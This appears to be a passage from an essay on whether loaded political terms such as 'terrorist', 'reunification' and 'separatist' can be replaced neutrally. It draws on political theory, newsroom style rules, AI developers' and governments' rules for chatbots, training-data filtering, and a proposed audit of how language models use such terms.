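Editors and developers can also replace a loaded term. A reporter who writes "militant" instead of "terrorist" hopes to describe the same event without condemning anyone. Political theorists have disagreed since the 1950s about whether this is possible. Their dispute is mostly about whole descriptions of politics, so it also helps show what stays the same when only one noun changes.

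### Oppenheim's neutral definitions

In *Interpersonal Freedom and Freedom of Action* (1955), Felix Oppenheim complained that people use "freedom" for whatever they value, from obeying the law to being well off. He thought he could give the word meanings that were "emotively neutral and operationally testable". Roughly, under his definition, one person makes another unfree to do something by making it impossible or punishable. A law against theft therefore makes people unfree to steal, and someone can say so without criticising the law.

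Oppenheim later called this kind of work conceptual reconstruction. Schliesser explains in *Ernest Nagel & Felix Oppenheim Respond to Leo Strauss* that Oppenheim treated his definitions as stipulations, which can be more or less useful but not true or false. He wanted them to let people with different moral views understand one another, and to give political scientists terms for research. He accepted that ordinary speech doesn't separate facts from values and claimed only that someone could design a language that does.

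This makes his view hard to refute by pointing to how people use "terrorist". The Global Terrorism Database's definition is a reconstruction of the kind he had in mind, and its coders can apply it without condemning anyone. But when a minister quotes the database's totals in a speech, the audience hears the word in its ordinary, condemning sense.

Oppenheim relied on the philosopher Ernest Nagel's 1961 distinction between characterizing and appraising judgements. A characterizing judgement estimates how far something fits a recognised type, while an appraising judgement approves or disapproves of it. Nagel's example was a biologist who calls an animal anaemic based on its blood, and who may also think that anaemia is bad for it. Nagel was answering Leo Strauss, who had argued that rejecting value judgements "prevents one from calling a spade a spade". Nagel conceded that the two kinds of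 judgement are often hard to separate in the social sciences. He claimed only that they can be separated in principle, which does not show that an editor working to a deadline can separate them.

### Connolly and Taylor on taking a point of view

The political theorist William Connolly argued in *The Terms of Political Discourse* (1974) that people always describe a situation from the standpoint of some interest, purpose or standard. According to an Open University course, he also applied Gallie's phrase "essentially contested" to key political concepts, including politics itself.

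Connolly's earlier essay *On 'Interests' in Politics* shows how a definition can favour someone without praising or blaming anyone. If a researcher defines people's interests as only what they currently ask for, the definition is easy to test, but it leaves out what they might want if they knew more or had grown up in other conditions. A broader definition would count those wants too. Either definition draws attention to some wants and away from others, so an official who prefers not to hear about the hypothetical wants has a reason to favour the narrower one.

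Charles Taylor, in *Neutrality in Political Science* (1967), accepted that isolated findings can be neutral. Someone can regret or welcome the fact that French workers tended to vote Communist. He thought that neutrality ends when political scientists try to explain such facts, and his argument goes roughly like this:

1. To explain politics, a theory has to pick out the important ways in which societies can differ.
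2. Those differences affect things that people need and want, such as peace or a say in government.
3. The fact that something meets people's needs is always a reason to call it good, though other reasons may outweigh it.
4. So anyone who accepts the theory has a reason to prefer some societies to others.

Taylor compared a theory to a map with a built-in "value slope". His main example was the theory of the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset, who held that class conflict never disappears. In Lipset's view, either it becomes so violent that only a despot can contain it, or one class keeps quiet while another rules, or the classes settle their differences peacefully through elections. A reader who accepts that these are the only options will find it hard not to prefer elections. A Marxist who disagrees has to reject the explanation as well as the preference, because Marxists believe that a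 classless society is possible.

Someone can still resist the preference for peace in two ways. They might claim that violent societies produce better art, while admitting that peace is otherwise better. Taylor called this overriding the judgement. Or they might claim that peaceful societies stagnate until somebody conquers them. Taylor called this undermining, and it changes the theory's account of what is possible.

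Taylor also discussed *Power and Society*, in which Harold Lasswell and Abraham Kaplan contrasted "juridical" with "tyrannical" rule and repeatedly told readers that their terms were purely descriptive. He thought better wording wouldn't have helped, because the "value force here is more than a question of wording". If one ruler follows known rules and another decides arbitrarily, most people will prefer the first whatever anyone calls them.

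Oppenheim could accept most of this and reply that the third step is itself a value judgement, though a very widely shared one. Taylor answered that when people call something good without relating it to any human need or purpose, we can't tell whether they are judging it or just expressing a liking for it. That seems right about peace, but it is less helpful when governments disagree about what people need. An official who believes that people need national unity as much as they need peace will see every secession as a change for the worse. Taylor would say that evidence can test this belief, because needs affect how people behave. Norwegians and Swedes got on well after 1905, which counts against the belief in that case at least.

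If Taylor is right, the wording isn't at fault when readers reach a verdict from an accurate description. Almost everyone who reads that gunmen shot people at a concert will condemn the gunmen, and an editor could prevent this only by leaving out the shooting.

### Replacing three words

Replacing "terrorist" with "militant" removes most of the condemnation, but it also removes description. In Britain a militant can be a trade unionist who is quick to strike. The word doesn't convey that the attackers wanted to frighten a wider public, and it hardly indicates whom they attacked. A reporter can state these facts separately, and Oppenheim would presumably have preferred a sentence about who attacked whom and why to any single noun.

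Whether "militant" adds a verdict depends largely on what else the reporter writes. If a newspaper calls some bombers terrorists and others militants, "militant" starts to sound like an excuse, but readers have much less reason to hear it that way if the paper uses it for all of them. In "Three soldiers and three militants died", the word "soldiers" still suggests that one side had a right to carry arms. "Six armed men died, three on each side" treats the two sides alike, but it hides who attacked the camp and could suggest that the sides were morally equivalent. Taylor's argument is stronger here, since removing one judgement has brought in another.

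Replacing "reunification" with "unification" is a smaller change, which drops the claim that the territories were once together. For Taiwan this avoids the dispute about what "China" refers to, but for Germany it leaves out something true. "Unification" still sounds like an achievement, and readers can't tell from it whether the people concerned agreed. In Taiwan's case the choice can even look partisan, because Taipei generally uses "unification" in English and Beijing uses "reunification". A more exact term is sometimes available. East Germany joined the Federal Republic in 1990 by "accession" under Article 23 of the West German constitution. Writers can't use that term for Taiwan yet, because nobody knows what procedure, if any, would apply.

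"Regime survival" is more precise than "stability" because it specifies what persists. But it leaves out peace and public order, which the official may also have meant, and it adds a new verdict, since "regime" is usually disparaging outside political science. "The government's survival" is just as precise and avoids that verdict.

Even "the government's survival" leaves a choice about what to measure. Without using a loaded word, a table that ranks countries by how long their governments last would make Kazakhstan's crackdown of January 2022 look like a success, and a table of deaths would make it look like a disaster. Connolly's point about criteria applies to this choice, and the most practical response is to report both how long the government lasted and how many people died.

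Oppenheim's method works quite well for presuppositions such as the "re-" in "reunification", because a writer can drop them or state them openly. It works less well for the selection of facts, because replacing the nouns doesn't change which facts the writer includes.

### Newsroom rules

The BBC (2025) allows its journalists to use "terrorist" only when they attribute the word to someone else. Otherwise, they should use words such as "bombers", "gunmen" or "militants". The BBC reasons that journalists shouldn't adopt other people's language as their own and should let audiences make their own assessments. In guidelines that took effect in September 2025, it extended the rule to the phrase "terrorist attacks".

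The BBC had first consulted the public and received 46 responses. Several argued that it should always call Hamas terrorists or follow the British government's list of banned organisations. The BBC replied that it doesn't ban the word and that no further change was needed.

The BBC has previously given other reasons for its caution about "terrorist". Its 2019 guidelines said the word could be "a barrier rather than an aid to understanding", according to Press Gazette's *BBC defends decision not to use word terrorist in Hamas reporting*. In an older statement that Press Gazette printed, the BBC also said it wanted to avoid making a value judgement about each event. An earlier version of its guidelines applied similar caution to "liberate", so the concern wasn't only about words of blame.

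The news agency Reuters also treats praise and blame alike. Its journalists don't call particular people "terrorists" or "freedom fighters" unless they attribute the words to someone, which Reuters explains as part of a general policy against emotive language. The Canadian Press, another agency, warns that calling one side terrorists makes the other side the good guys. It adds that words such as "bombers" are more specific, according to The Conversation's *Terrorist vs militant*.

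Critics say leaving out an accurate word is also a value judgement. Reaction's opinion piece about Hamas, *The BBC has blundered*, makes this objection. The Times of Israel's *BBC to stop using the word ‘terror’ to describe attacks* quotes a British MP, Andrew Bridgen, who accused the BBC of trying to "sanitize" what terrorists do.

The critics are right that when an attack plainly meets a published definition of terrorism, a newsroom that never says so has left out a fact. But the BBC's rule allows a journalist to report that the attackers targeted civilians to frighten others, and that Britain lists their organisation as terrorist. The journalist just can't use the noun in the BBC's own voice. The BBC is declining to use a word without denying that it applies, as Oscar Wilde did when he refused the word "blasphemous".

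Attribution works best when reporters quote more than one party. Both reporters who covered the Karachi attack took most of their account from the military's press office. If every label in a story comes from one government, readers can learn from careful quotation whose verdict they are reading, but they still see only that government's verdict.

### Rules for chatbots

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks them to use neutral terms instead of loaded ones by default, because Claude, like a judge or a mediator, serves people on different sides of deep political divisions. Anthropic also warns against false balance where the evidence is clear. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec deals more with whole answers than with vocabulary. OpenAI tells its models to take an objective point of view by default and to describe significant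 positions fairly, because they should let users reach their own conclusions rather than steer them.

Neither company can decide in advance which term is neutral in every dispute. The BBC gives its journalists a list of alternatives to "terrorist", but a developer who asks for "neutral terminology" leaves the choice to what the model learned in pretraining and to the people or models that rate its answers. In the experiment by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, swapping loaded terms changed some models' answers much more than others', so testing a model is more reliable than relying on its developer's stated aims.

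China's rules require a particular verdict. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, companies must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites separatism or undermines national unity and social stability. The stated purposes include protecting national security, the public interest and the lawful rights of citizens. The Chinese for "national unity" here is *guojia tongyi*, and Beijing translates the same *tongyi* as "reunification". A chatbot can't satisfy these rules just by using a neutral noun, because they restrict which positions it may advance.

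Under a technical standard that China issued in 2024, companies must test for this with at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it shouldn't, including questions about China's political system and history. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second. If a company fears punishment for wrong answers but its model can rarely refuse such questions, it has a strong reason to train the model on the official answers. This could be part of why Yang and colleagues found so few refusals in newer Qwen models, although their audit can't confirm it.

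The United States government has also tried to define neutrality. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requiring agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as its example of an ideological dogma. A company could agree that models should be neutral and still object that "woke" and "dogma" are themselves loaded terms.

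### Removing a government's text

Developers can also try to keep an official verdict out of a model by removing the text that carries it. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, did this for a 30-billion-parameter model that the Latvian company Tilde built for 34 European languages. Their reason was that propaganda from Russian state-controlled media fills the web, and then chatbots, with falsehoods.

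They first removed websites on blacklists, drawing on work by bodies such as Latvia's media regulator. They still found strongly pro-Russian and anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining documents, so they used a statistical method to sort the Russian text into 200 clusters based on shared words. They then deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

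Unlike the publisher blacklist, the clusters select text by subject. A Russian exile's essay against the invasion and a state broadcaster's defence of it share most of their keywords, so the method probably deleted both. For the same reason, it probably deleted both what gay Russians wrote about their lives and what officials wrote to condemn them. Tilde's developers had a good reason to distrust much of this material, but their filter will also have removed accurate descriptions and opposing verdicts.

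The main objection to filtering is that a model needs contrast to recognise a verdict as one party's. In the example of the invented agency and wire service, a learner given equal amounts of text from each reduces its log loss by 0.368 if it works out who is speaking. The gain falls to 0.135 if a developer deletes 90% of the agency's text, and to zero if the developer deletes all of it. With none of the agency's text left, the wire service's vocabulary looks like the only way to talk about the subject. The model may then sound neutral to people who share the wire service's outlook.

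A filtered model may also be worse at recognising the material its developers wanted to keep out. A model that has read few Russian state media articles could miss the allusions when a user pastes one in, just as Beyondsoft's young censors missed allusions to Tiananmen before they were taught about it.

Tilde's case is less extreme. Its training collection still contained about 77 billion tokens of Russian, nearly three times as much as Ukrainian, and foreign newspapers often quote the Kremlin. The model could learn from those quotations that Russian officials speak of a "special military operation". Bergmanis and colleagues tested the model on five benchmarks of grammar, reading and general knowledge, so the scores can't show whether the filter changed its political answers.

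Filtering also has benefits that are easy to overlook when considering contrast. Waight and colleagues found that a few thousand scripted articles made a model noticeably more favourable to China's government, and repeated falsehoods have no value. A developer who worries about both problems could delete duplicates and keep one copy of each article, labelled with its publisher. The label would make the source easy to learn, and deleting duplicates would make the falsehoods less frequent.

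Governments can use the same kind of filtering for the opposite purpose. China's 2024 standard bars developers from collecting text from a source if more than 5% of its content is unlawful or harmful, and lists incitement to separatism as harmful. Tilde's developers and a Chinese company following that standard could both describe their filters as protection against harmful text, and both would leave their models with less of the contrast they need.

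### An audit for "separatist"

Researchers who want to know what a model does with a loaded term have to test the description and the verdict separately. For "separatist", they could do it in four steps:

1. **Ask for the criteria.** The model states what a person must do or want to count as a separatist, without judging it. Good answers mention taking a territory out of the state that governs it. An answer that includes violence or foreign backing has already added something.
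2. **Apply them to matched cases.** The model reads about a party that won a regional election, has used no violence and wants independence. The researchers then change only the names, from Catalonia and Spain to Chechnya and Russia or to an invented region and state. In a second version the party wants only autonomy.
3. **Ask for a judgement without the word.** The model advises on whether the government should let the party hold a rally. Half the descriptions call it "a separatist party" and half just "a party". Both versions state its aim, so the word adds nothing about what the party wants.
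4. **Ask whose judgement it is.** The model says who would call this party separatist, who would object, and why.

The second step is the best test of the description. If a model applies the word to 95% of the parties that want independence and 10% of those that want autonomy, regardless of the names, it is following the stated criterion. If it applies the word to 95% of the parties that want to leave Russia but only 10% of those that want to leave Georgia, it has learned Moscow's usage, even if it defined the word perfectly in the first step.

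The third step is a better test than comparing "the Ukrainian government" with "the Kiev regime", because those two phrases suggest different facts. Some difference would remain, because a reader might take "separatist" as a sign that the writer is hostile, or as a sign that the party has done something the description leaves out. Researchers could check for this by repeating the test with "secessionist", which describes the same aim and usually sounds less hostile.

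| Label when only the names change | Advice when "separatist" is added | Whose judgement, according to the model | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The state's and its supporters' | The model uses the description and knows that the verdict belongs to someone |
| Stays the same | Becomes harsher | The state's and its supporters' | It can identify the verdict's owner, but its advice follows the verdict anyway |
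| Stays the same | Becomes harsher | Nobody's in particular | It treats the condemnation as part of the facts |
| Follows one government's interests | Stays the same | That government's | It imitates official usage without judging by it |
| Follows one government's interests | Becomes harsher | Nobody's in particular | It has taken over both the usage and the verdict |

If the advice is equally harsh with and without the word, the verdict is against the wish for independence itself, and a rule about vocabulary won't change it. If the model's English answer is that "separatist" is nobody's judgement in particular, that may be correct, because many scholars use the word without hostility. The same answer about *fenlie* in Chinese would be much harder to defend.

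A single run can't show how settled any of these patterns is, so researchers would have to repeat the questions across languages and users.

Connolly would point out that the audit also reflects a point of view, because somebody has to decide which cases match. In March 2014 Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, cited Kosovo, which had declared independence from Serbia in 2008, as a precedent for Crimea. Western governments answered that Kosovo was different, because Serbian forces had driven out hundreds of thousands of its people and the United Nations had then administered it for years. An auditor who decides whether the two cases match is also deciding whether to accept that answer. Invented regions make the choice easier to see, since the auditor has to write down every fact the two cases share. Someone who thinks past expulsions matter can add them to one description and see whether the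 model's answer changes.
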